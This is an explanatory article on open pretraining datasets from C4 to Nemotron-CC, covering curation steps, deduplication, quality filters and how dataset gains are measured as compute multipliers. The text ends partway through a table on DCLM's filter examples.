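# Open Pretraining Datasets from C4 to Nemotron-CC as a Record of the Returns to Data Curation

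## Pretraining data, and how a better dataset is measured in compute

An open pretraining dataset is a large body of text published for anyone to use in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on a particular task or learning from human feedback, start from the pretrained model.

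Since 2019, researchers have published a series of open pretraining datasets: C4 from Google, The Pile from the research group EleutherAI, RefinedWeb from the Technology Innovation Institute, FineWeb from the company Hugging Face, DCLM from a large group of universities and companies, Nemotron-CC from Nvidia, and others. All draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They differ mostly in data curation, which is everything done to the raw text before training. The companies behind the strongest models seldom publish their curation methods, so this series is the main public evidence on how much a model improves when only the text changes.

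### What Common Crawl contains

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl, the nonprofit that runs the archive of the same name, in 2007 to supply web-scale data to researchers who had no crawling infrastructure. It has collected pages since 2008, holds more than 10 petabytes and releases a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl announced that its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. English is over-represented in the archive. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 had trained on some filtered version of it.

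Most of a crawl is not text. The raw WARC files hold each page's full HTML and the server's response, while separate WET files hold the text that Common Crawl has extracted. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the compressed raw files for that month take up 84.78 tebibytes and the extracted text 5.84, about 7% as much.

Much of the extracted text is also useless. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced C4, reported that most of it was not natural language, and found gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that training on such text can harm a model, possibly because people rarely use the model for anything that resembles it. It also warns that a filter that discards too much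 leaves too little to train on, since pretraining usually makes only one pass over its data, or a few.

### The stages of curation

1. Extraction takes the readable text out of a page's HTML and leaves the menus and scripts behind. Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in Common Crawl's own WET files and ran a separate tool, trafilatura, on the raw pages instead.
2. Language and rule filters come next. A small classifier guesses each page's language, and hand-written tests (rule-based filters) drop pages that are very short, say, or that repeat the same phrase over and over.
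3. Deduplication removes copies, which the web produces in bulk through mirrors, aggregators and page templates. Exact methods look for identical strings; fuzzy ones also catch near-copies, and the FineWeb team set theirs to target documents at least 75% alike.
4. Quality scoring applies a trained filter, a classifier that has learned from examples of good and ordinary pages and gives every page a score. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, the paper behind DCLM, kept the best-scoring 10%.
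5. Mixing combines web text with other sources in chosen proportions. Meta's first Llama model used about 67% web text, with the rest from Wikipedia, books, code and similar collections.
6. Rewriting changes the words themselves. A language model may paraphrase whole documents to make additional training text, as in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), or a system may make programmatic edits to existing pages, as in *UltraX* (2026).

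Few datasets use all six, and the order can vary. The FineWeb team, for instance, went back and added more rule filters after deduplication.

Curation uses compute, which the usual accounting leaves out. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* excludes the operations spent on generating paraphrases from the training budget, on the ground that paraphrasing can run separately from the training loop. This is reasonable if many training runs share the rewritten text, but it overstates the saving for a single run.

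### Counting training compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on, repeats included. The 6 comes from a rough count. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the model, and the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much again. So a model with 6.9 billion parameters that trains on 138 billion tokens needs 6 × 6.9 billion × 138 billion, or about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Li and colleagues put the cost of that run at roughly 3,700 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Conventions differ slightly. Some researchers leave out of N the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and this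 matters little as long as both sides of a comparison follow the same rule.

A fixed budget C can pay for a large model and little text or for a small model and much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied this trade-off in 2022 with a family of models that included one named Chinchilla. They fitted a formula for the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reproduce as

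L(N, D) = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the text grows. The third, the irreducible loss, depends on neither. A Chinchilla-optimal run divides its compute between N and D to minimize the loss, and the common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C = 120N², so four times the compute trains a model twice the size on twice the text. The 6.9-billion-parameter run above follows this rule exactly. Developers often train on far more tokens than the rule gives, because a small model costs less to run once trained. DCLM's largest run trained a model of the same size on about 2.6 trillion tokens, nearly nineteen times as many as the rule gives.

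### The compute multiplier

Suppose a new dataset raises a model's benchmark score from 40 to 46. The six-point gain is hard to interpret because the difficulty of gaining a point depends on the benchmark and on where the model starts. Researchers therefore convert the gain into compute by estimating how much more training on the old dataset would have produced the same improvement.

Take two datasets, A and B, and one model recipe, which means everything about a training run except the data: architecture, optimizer, initialization, learning-rate schedule. Write A(C) for the score that a run on dataset A reaches with compute C, and B(C) for the score on dataset B. The compute multiplier of B over A at C is the number f for which

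B(C/f) = A(C)

If f is 3, a run on B needs a third of the compute to match a run on A. Both runs must use the same training recipe for this comparison to hold. Li and colleagues complain that researchers often compare datasets through models with different architectures, hyperparameters or budgets, which leaves it unclear whether the data made the difference.

The research organisation Epoch AI illustrates the same idea by plotting capability against training compute on a logarithmic scale. Better software shifts the curve to the left, and the length of the shift gives the multiplier f. If the two curves are parallel, f is the same everywhere, but often they are not, and f then depends on where along the curve it is measured.

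Suppose a model trained on dataset A scores 20 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, while a model trained on dataset B scores 30 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs but gains only 8 points per tenfold increase.

| Compute spent on A | Score | Compute B needs for that score | Multiplier f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 30 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 10²¹ | 40 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 5.6 |
| 10²² | 50 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 3.2 |

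A small laboratory would correctly report that B is worth ten times the compute, and one with a budget a hundred times larger would correctly report about three times. At 10²⁴ FLOPs the two lines meet at a score of 70, and B no longer has an advantage. If B had gained 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, as A does, the multiplier would have been 10 at every budget.

Even at a fixed 10²¹ FLOPs, the multiplier depends on which dataset's run is the reference. If it is A's run, which scores 40, the multiplier is 5.6. If it is B's run, which scores 46, the multiplier is 4.0, because A would need 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs to match that score.

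Gundlach and colleagues formalize the distinction by defining a function f(C) over the whole range of compute and using "multiplier" only for its value at one chosen point. They developed the definition for architectures and training methods, where they measured a multiplier that grew with scale, but it applies unchanged to data. If scores on dataset A level off below what B achieves, no amount of compute on A will match B, and the multiplier does not exist at that score. A milder but common problem is that the weaker dataset reaches the target score only beyond the largest run anyone trained, so researchers have to extrapolate its curve.

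*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) trained one model design on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, a subset that a classifier selected for educational content, and fitted a curve of benchmark score against compute for each dataset. In projections from these curves, FineWeb needed about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as FineWeb-Edu to reach a set of reference scores from GPT-3. This ratio holds only for those scores.

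### Why prediction loss cannot rank datasets

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over pages held out of training. It would seem a natural choice for the vertical axis because it is precise and changes smoothly with compute. Architecture research relies on it, since two architectures can train on the same corpus and be tested on the same held-out pages.

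Loss can't be used to compare datasets directly, because each model is tested on text from its own corpus, and some text is easier to predict. Suppose half the tokens in corpus A come from menus and cookie notices, and the other half from ordinary prose. A model trained on A has a loss of 0.1 on the first half and 3.0 on the second, for an average of 1.55. Corpus B contains only prose, and a model trained on B reaches a loss of 2.8. The second model is better at prose but has a much higher average loss. Testing both models on the same pages does not solve the problem, because the model whose corpus more closely resembles the chosen pages will have the lower loss.

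The floor in the Chinchilla formula changes for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues treat this floor, the irreducible loss, as the inherent unpredictability of the text. They collect estimates of 1.69 for DeepMind's MassiveText, 1.87 for C4, and between 1.68 and 2.01 in a study that used RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. Some of the spread is fitting error, because a second team got 1.8 when it refitted DeepMind's own data. But the differences are large compared with the gains at stake, so *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* fits separate floors for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. Gundlach and colleagues call perplexity, the exponential of the loss, "a dataset-relative benchmark", but they ran no experiments on data.

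Loss is still useful for comparing models trained on the same corpus. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used held-out loss to find the best model size for each combination of corpus, recipe and budget, then compared corpora by benchmark score. But even on a single corpus, the training recipe with the lowest loss may not have the highest benchmark score. This happened in *ArchSpace* (2026), among a set of pretraining runs that all finished within 1% of the lowest loss.

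### CORE, MMLU and OLMES

So comparisons of datasets rest on benchmark scores, and three suites recur in them.

Li and colleagues built CORE for this purpose. From a suite of 53 tests, they picked 22 whose scores vary little from run to run, even for small models. One is HellaSwag, in which the model must pick the sensible continuation of a short passage. They rescale accuracy on each test so that guessing scores 0 and answering everything correctly scores 1, then average the results. On a test with four-option questions, a model that answers 55% correctly gets (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.40, or 40 points out of 100.

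MMLU is a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects that developers widely use to compare base models, which have had only pretraining. It is less useful at small scale, where scores can be close to the 25% that guessing earns on four-option questions. When Li and colleagues tried six settings of their trained filter with 6.9-billion-parameter models and 138 billion tokens, MMLU accuracy ranged only from 24% to 29%, while the same models' CORE scores ranged from 34.7 to 41.0.

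Patel and Han used OLMES, a standardized suite of ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They describe the benchmarks as relatively easy, which suits the small models they trained. They also warn that a coding or problem-solving benchmark would have produced very different multipliers, and that different kinds of data work would probably have raised scores on it.

Benchmark scores are noisier than loss. In the experiments on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, compute multipliers based on accuracy fluctuated more than those based on loss. Researchers usually reduce this noise by repeating runs. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their data, with different random samples and different starting values, and averaged the results. They also kept only benchmarks whose scores were stable between runs, rose steadily during training and were better than guessing at that model size. These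 steps make small experiments informative, but choosing benchmarks this way biases the measurement toward abilities that small models already have.

### Outputs and inputs

The multipliers of successive datasets, listed by date, show how much training compute each improvement in data has saved. Experiments on model recipes provide a second series in the same unit. The return on either kind of work is the ratio of these outputs to the inputs, which are the number of people who worked on the problem, how long they worked, and how much compute their experiments used. If data work and architecture work had each produced a threefold multiplier over the same years, but ten times as many people had worked on architecture, the return on architecture work would have been much lower. Economists of AI research summarise the relation between effort and output with a returns parameter, r, the number of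 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort.

The dataset papers supply the compute savings for that calculation, as does Patel and Han's experiment, which compares data and recipes from 2019 to 2025. Whether data research has yielded more or less per unit of effort than research on architectures and optimizers also depends on the effort spent on each, which is much harder to find in public.

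## Datasets built with hand-written rules: C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb, FineWeb

In 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released OpenWebText, an open imitation of the private web corpus that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. It holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so human readers did most of the selecting.

Four much larger corpora followed over the next five years.

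| Corpus | Released | Raw source | Size before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 2019 | Pages linked from Reddit | About 9 billion tokens after |
| C4 | October 2019 | Common Crawl's extracted text, April 2019 | 6.1 TB to 745 GB (about 172 billion tokens) |
| The Pile | January 2021 | 22 sources, one of them Common Crawl | 825 GiB after |
| RefinedWeb | June 2023 | Raw HTML from all crawls, 2008 to early 2023 | About 20 trillion to 5 trillion tokens, 600 billion of them public |
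| FineWeb | June 2024 | Raw HTML from 96 crawls | 36 trillion to 15 trillion tokens |

The "before" sizes start from different points. C4's is English text that had gone through no other filter, while FineWeb's 36 trillion tokens had already passed a first round of rules. RefinedWeb's is an estimate based on the quarter of the English text that its builders kept. Published token counts for C4 also disagree. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reports about 360 billion, but a year later the FineWeb team, also led by Guilherme Penedo, reported 172 billion. The lower number is more plausible. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports about 0.23 tokens per byte on filtered web text, and at that rate C4's 745 GB comes to 171 billion tokens.

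### C4: cleaning one crawl

Raffel and colleagues built C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, while testing which design choices mattered for Google's T5 model. They took a single month of the plain text that Common Crawl supplies and cleaned it with a few simple rules, some of which came from earlier projects:

- Keep only lines that have at least three words and end in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
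- Drop pages with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop any page that contains a word from a public list of obscene words.
- Delete lines that mention JavaScript, since most are warnings to turn it on.
- Drop pages that contain the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which usually means code.
- Keep one copy of any three-sentence span that occurs more than once.
- Keep only pages that a language detector rates at least 99% likely to be English.

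To check that the rules helped, the team made a second version of the corpus using only the language detector and pretrained the same model on each version. The model had 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers and trained on about 34 billion tokens by restoring words deleted from the text. The team then fine-tuned each model on seven test tasks, and the filtered text gave the better score on all of them. The scores were 71.36 against 68.04 on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, and 80.88 against 78.78 on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages. On translation, the gap was under half a point. Later teams scored their models without fine-tuning, so these gaps are not comparable with theirs.

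In the same experiment, several smaller corpora did as well as C4 or better. A model trained on 20 GB of Wikipedia and e-books scored 73.24 on SuperGLUE. Nearly all of its lead over the C4 model came from one reading test with passages largely from fiction, where it scored 50.93 and the C4 model scored 25.78. A model trained on news sites did better than the C4 model on a reading test about news. The team also applied an imitation of OpenAI's Reddit method to a year of crawls. This yielded only 17 GB of text, about a fortieth of C4, but the model trained on it matched or beat the C4 model on most tasks.

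So at this scale, the benefit did not come from C4's size. Raffel and colleagues argued for large corpora because longer training improves a model and repeating a small corpus too often harms it. When they filled the 34-billion-token budget by repeating 8 million tokens 4,096 times, the SuperGLUE score fell to 59.29. Repeating 537 million tokens 64 times did no clear damage.

The obscene-word rule had a drawback that none of these tests could detect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the pages that the filters had removed and found that the word list disproportionately cut text from and about minorities. The remaining pages included machine-translated text, benchmark examples, and a significant amount of text from patents and US military websites.

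### The Pile: mixing 22 sources

EleutherAI assembled The Pile by hand from 22 sources. Gao and colleagues argued that a model trained on many kinds of good text would generalize better across subjects. Filtered Common Crawl makes up only 18% of the mixture. Biomedical papers from PubMed Central make up 14%, books copied from a private file-sharing tracker 12%, pages linked from Reddit 10%, scientific preprints 9% and code from GitHub 8%. The rest includes court opinions, patents, film subtitles, chat logs and Enron emails.

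Much of the work on The Pile was finding a usable signal of quality for each source. The team took only GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, it kept the top three answers with at least three upvotes. The team also used its judgment to set how often a model sees each source, favoring academic text and small sources that would otherwise have had little effect. Common Crawl appears once in each pass over The Pile, most academic text twice and Wikipedia three times, so 825 GiB of text becomes 1,254 GiB.

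The Pile rejects C4's approach for its web portion and describes several of C4's rules as too aggressive, including the punctuation test and the removal of three-sentence repeats. It also argues that filtering whole pages could not repair Common Crawl's extracted text, because the menus and footers sit inside otherwise good pages. Its web text instead comes from running an extraction tool called jusText on the raw HTML of a small random sample of crawls from 2013 to 2020. The tool was chosen by looking at its output, since resources were lacking for a proper comparison.

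The Pile's team combined hand-written rules with a small classifier trained to tell Reddit-linked pages from ordinary crawl pages, a method OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They used it to select about 24% of the extracted text, a share they chose to reach the size they needed. Memory limits kept them from deduplicating the whole corpus, so they removed near-copies only within the Common Crawl portion, where 26% of documents were duplicates, and within the Reddit portion, where 28% were.

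For its main test, the team trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models, each on about 40 GB of text (roughly 12 billion tokens for The Pile). One was trained on The Pile, one on CC-100 (an earlier filtered web corpus), and one on unfiltered English pages from Common Crawl. The team removed any text that overlapped with the test sets.

| Training text | Loss on held-out Pile text (bits per byte) | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
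|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.943 | 5.59 | 50.1% |
| CC-100 | 1.329 | 8.27 | 49.7% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 1.128 | 11.75 | 43.8% |

Lower is better in the first two columns. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, is the only column that measures a task, and there The Pile barely beat CC-100. The other two columns favor The Pile because its model had trained on text of the same kind, including three passes over Wikipedia. The RefinedWeb team later showed how such a comparison can mislead by training 1-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens each. The model trained on The Pile had a much lower loss on Pile text than the model trained on deduplicated web pages (0.88 against 1.05 bits per byte), but a lower average score on three benchmarks (43.7 against 47.1).

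The model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl predicted Pile text better than the CC-100 model did, although it did worse on the other two measures. CC-100 includes only pages that a small model scored as similar to Wikipedia, and Gao and colleagues suspected that this filtering had removed too much variety.

### RefinedWeb: web text alone

Penedo and colleagues at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, who were building the Falcon models, set out to show that web pages alone could train a strong model, given better extraction and much stricter deduplication. By 2023 developers generally accepted that a strong model also needed curated text such as books and papers. Penedo's team doubted this, and also thought that hand curation would run out of text. By the Chinchilla rule, a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 trillion tokens, about ten times what any of the largest public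 English corpora held. To make the test fair, they blocked Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit, Stack Overflow and the other main online sources of The Pile.

The RefinedWeb pipeline started from raw HTML, as The Pile's did. It removed adult and fraudulent sites before any compute-heavy processing, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on the words in each web address. The team checked the blocklist by hand because it also blocked popular blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. They then extracted the text with trafilatura and dropped non-English pages, which left 48% of the original documents.

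The quality rules, taken from DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, remove pages that repeat lines or phrases too often, have an abnormal length, or contain too many symbols per word. The team added rules that delete single lines, such as "3 likes" counters, navigation buttons and lines written mostly in capitals, and dropped any page that lost more than 5% of its words this way. About 23% of documents remained. Unlike Gao and colleagues, the team used no trained quality filter, partly because they were concerned about the kind of bias that Dodge and colleagues had documented in C4's word list.

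Deduplication then removed about half of the remaining text. The first pass used MinHash, a method for estimating how alike two pages are without comparing them directly. A program lists every run of five consecutive tokens in a page, turns each run into a random-looking number with a hash function, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two pages end up with the same smallest number equals their similarity s, which is the number of runs the pages share divided by the number that appear in either. The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into r groups of b numbers each. It treats two pages as copies if all the numbers in at least one group agree, which happens with probability

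P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

To find near-duplicate pages, RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, while The Pile had used only 10 hash functions. These settings catch more than 99% of page pairs that are 80% similar. The second pass removed any passage of more than 50 consecutive tokens that appeared in exactly the same form elsewhere. The corpus was too large to process at once, so the team split it into 100 parts and also dropped any page whose web address they had already kept in an earlier part.

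The comparison with The Pile and C4 used the same model recipe throughout and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Training corpus | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| RefinedWeb before deduplication | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb before rules and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
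| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |

RefinedWeb beat The Pile by 2.8 points at the smaller size and 1.9 at the larger. It led C4 by only 0.5 and 0.2 points, which may be chance, since the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. The team also trained models of 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, and these matched GPT-3 models of similar size. A 1.3-billion-parameter control model trained on The Pile performed about as well as another group's Pile model, which suggests that the team's training setup did not account for the gain.

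The benchmarks in these tests mostly concern common sense and general knowledge. They do not measure ability in code, law or mathematics, where much of The Pile's text would help. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title, *Outperforming Curated Corpora with Web Data, and Web Data Only*. The institute itself trained the main Falcon models on a mixture of 84% web text and 16% curated sources, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

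The RefinedWeb paper also ran the other corpora through its pipeline, again with 1-billion-parameter models. Deduplication raised the score every time. It removed 45% of The Pile for a gain of 1.1 points, 61% of OSCAR-22.01 for a gain of 2.9, and only 8% of C4 for a gain of 0.2. OSCAR-22.01 is a web corpus whose standard version still contained its duplicates. The rule filters helped less reliably and slightly lowered the score for OSCAR-22.01.

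After both steps, C4 reached 56.4%, slightly above RefinedWeb. So RefinedWeb's advantage over C4 was mostly quantity. The RefinedWeb team had found a way to extract trillions of tokens of about the same quality, and they noted that C4's stricter rules would have left less than the 3 to 6 trillion tokens they wanted.

EleutherAI had found little difference in scores between Pythia models trained on The Pile with and without near-copies. Penedo and colleagues offered several explanations for why their result differed. The Pythia team had removed only 30% of the text, because it did no exact matching, and had then repeated part of the data to make up the shortfall. Duplicates on the web may also be worse text, such as spam, than duplicates in curated sources. Penedo and colleagues' own small test supports the first explanation. MinHash alone raised the average of three benchmarks from 43.5 to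 46.6, removing exact copies alone raised it to 47.2, and doing both raised it to 47.1. They kept MinHash anyway because it shrinks the corpus before exact matching, which takes more compute.

### FineWeb: testing every step

Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face used RefinedWeb's web-only approach and tested each step of the pipeline separately. For each choice, they trained 1.71-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data. Most filter tests used about 28 billion training tokens, and some deduplication tests used 350 billion. They trained over 70 models in all.

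FineWeb first confirmed that a model trained on text trafilatura extracted from raw HTML outperformed one trained on Common Crawl's own extracted text. It then applied an adult-site blocklist, the 0.65 English threshold and the Gopher rules, all of which RefinedWeb had also used. These filters improved scores again and left 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls.

The next step, removing near-copies across all 96 crawls together, helped little, although the team had expected it to work best. They started with the newest crawl and worked backward, so each older crawl lost every page that a newer one already contained. The oldest crawls lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained in total. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored only a little better than one trained on text with no duplicates removed, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

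To find out why, they examined a crawl from late 2013. Deduplication had kept 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. They removed the near-copies within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that and another on the kept text. The model trained on the discarded text was better. In the samples they read, the kept text contained more ads, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online and so turn up again in later crawls, while pages found only in 2013 had probably disappeared soon afterward.

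The team then removed near-copies within each crawl separately. That left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them matched RefinedWeb's score. Several milder forms of deduplication across crawls did no better. The team hypothesizes that the benefit comes from removing enormous clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies that appear in every crawl. They also suspect that removing pages that occur fewer than about 100 times, or roughly once per crawl, can do harm.

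There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. First, RefinedWeb also dropped web addresses that recurred across crawls and scored just as well, so the result may depend on the other steps in the pipeline. Second, the test used only 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, under 2%. In a random sample that small, a page present in all 96 crawls appears once or twice on average. Training on the whole corpus would repeat it up to 96 times, which the experiment did not test.

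FineWeb's MinHash settings also needed much less compute, with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8. The formula above gives the chance that each pipeline detects a pair of similar pages.

| Similarity of two pages | RefinedWeb (450 groups of 20) | FineWeb (14 groups of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 21% |
| 75% | 76% | 77% |
| 80% | 99% | 92% |

RefinedWeb and FineWeb are about equally likely to flag two pages that are 75% alike as duplicates. But FineWeb's cutoff is less sharp, so it removes more pages that are only loosely similar and misses more close copies.

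After deduplication, FineWeb still trailed C4 on some benchmarks, notably HellaSwag, so the team tested C4's rules one at a time on the April 2019 crawl that C4 came from. Applying all the rules matched C4's HellaSwag score. The punctuation rule gave the largest single gain but removed about 30% of tokens. The other rules together did better than it and removed only about 7%, so the team adopted them without the punctuation rule.

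They replaced it with a milder version that came out of the failed deduplication. The two versions of the 2013 crawl gave them a sample of better text and a sample of worse text. They computed more than 50 statistics on both, such as average line length, and looked for thresholds that separated the two. For example, documents in which under 12% of lines end in punctuation were much more common in the worse sample. This method produced 16 candidate rules, which they tested with 28-billion-token runs. They kept three:

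- Drop pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation (10% of tokens).
- Drop pages where at least 10% of characters are in duplicated lines (12% of tokens).
- Drop pages where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters (4% of tokens).

Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%, enough to pass C4. That gain is small for the effort it took to find. The team derived the rules from one 2013 crawl and tested them on one from 2019. The final corpus had 15 trillion tokens, and the team replaced email and public IP addresses with placeholders before releasing it. The team also used the same benchmarks to choose the rules and to compare FineWeb with other datasets, so some of its lead may come from fitting those benchmarks.

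## Datasets built with trained filters and rewritten text: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, Nemotron-CC and after

FineWeb's rules tested the form of a page, such as how many of its lines end in punctuation, so a worthless page with tidy punctuation could easily pass. In 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline each added a trained filter that scores a page's wording, and each discarded about nine tenths of the text that had passed its rules.

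Making a trained filter takes four steps:

1. Collect examples of pages worth keeping, usually with a random sample of ordinary pages for contrast.
2. Train a small classifier on the examples.
3. Run the classifier on every page in the corpus, so that each page has a score.
4. Keep the pages above a chosen score.

The Pile's team built its Reddit-based classifier this way. Teams building newer corpora mostly changed the training examples, and from 2025 some also rewrote the pages.

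| Corpus | Year | Selected from | Basis of selection | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | FineWeb | Educational value | 1.3 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | All of Common Crawl before 2023 | Likeness to instructions and plain explanations | 3.8 trillion |
| Nemotron-CC | 2025 | 99 crawls, 2013 to 2024 | Best score from three classifiers | 6.3 trillion, 1.9 trillion of them rephrased |
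| Ultra-FineWeb | 2025 | FineWeb and Chinese web corpora | Likeness to text that had improved a test model | 1 trillion English, 120 billion Chinese |
| FineWeb-Mask | 2026 | FineWeb | Quality and variety together | 1.5 trillion |

### Grading pages with a language model

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 random pages from one crawl for educational value, from 0 to 5. They prompted the model to add up points criterion by criterion, which worked better than a single overall rating. They also told it to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts could get the top grades.

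A 70-billion-parameter model is far too slow to grade 15 trillion tokens, so the team trained a small classifier to imitate it. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers x that represents its content, and a linear formula predicts the grade:

grade ≈ w·x + b

The team left the embedding model unchanged and fitted only the weights w and the constant b, using 410,000 of the graded pages. On the other 50,000, held back as a check, the classifier's decisions matched Llama 3's with an F1 score of 82%. F1 falls both when a filter keeps bad pages and when it drops good ones.

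The team then graded all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 H100 GPU hours, and kept pages with a rounded grade of 3 or more. It chose 3 as the best compromise between scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and scores on tests such as HellaSwag.

The main test trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for the model trained on plain FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model had already reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. So on this one exam the filter had about the same effect as a ninefold increase in training compute, far more than the 1.5- to 1.6-fold increase that the scaling study described earlier projected from GPT-3's reference scores.

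The filter lowers scores on some other tests. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 10.8 points higher on the easier half of ARC and 9.4 points higher on the harder half. It scored 2.8 points lower on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, 1.2 points lower on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and 0.7 points lower on HellaSwag.

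The filter's effect on subject matter probably explains this. Penedo and colleagues sorted 50,000 pages from each corpus by topic and found much more on education, history and culture in FineWeb-Edu, and less on business, law, entertainment and travel. The FineWeb-Edu model also predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and program code better, while the FineWeb model better predicted general web pages and social media.

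### Choosing the examples

Li and colleagues started from rawer material, extracting the text of every page that Common Crawl had collected before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. The choice of extraction tool affected the model's score. With the same rules applied afterward, a 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 20.7 on CORE when trained on Common Crawl's own extracted text, 24.5 when trained on text from trafilatura and 24.1 when trained on text from resiliparse. The team chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

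| Stage | Share of the original documents left |
|---|---|
| Language filter, address blocklist and rules, copied from RefinedWeb | 19.9% |
| Deduplication with a Bloom filter | 13.7% |
| Trained filter, keeping the best-scoring 10% | 1.4% |

A Bloom filter is a compact record used to check whether an item has probably appeared before, without storing the item itself. A program reads the pages once and drops a page if most of its short runs of words are already in the record. Models trained on text deduplicated this way scored within 0.2 CORE points of models trained on text deduplicated with MinHash, and the Bloom filter was easier to run on more than 10 terabytes of text.

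For the last stage the team tried seven kinds of filter. It trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens for each.

| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| None (rules and deduplication only) | 27.5 |
| Top 20% of pages by PageRank, which counts links | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
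| Pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Pages on which that model often has the next word among its top guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

fastText is also the simplest classifier on the list. It learns a vector for each word and for each pair of neighboring words, averages the vectors over the page, and computes from the average the probability that the page belongs with the good examples. It ignores the order of the words beyond those pairs, but it runs quickly on ordinary processors.

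The DCLM team trained its quality filter on about 400,000 documents. Half were random pages that had passed the rule-based filters. The other half, used as examples of good text, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public set of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. To test the choice of good examples, the team changed only those examples and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens.

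| Good examples | Share of pages kept | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |
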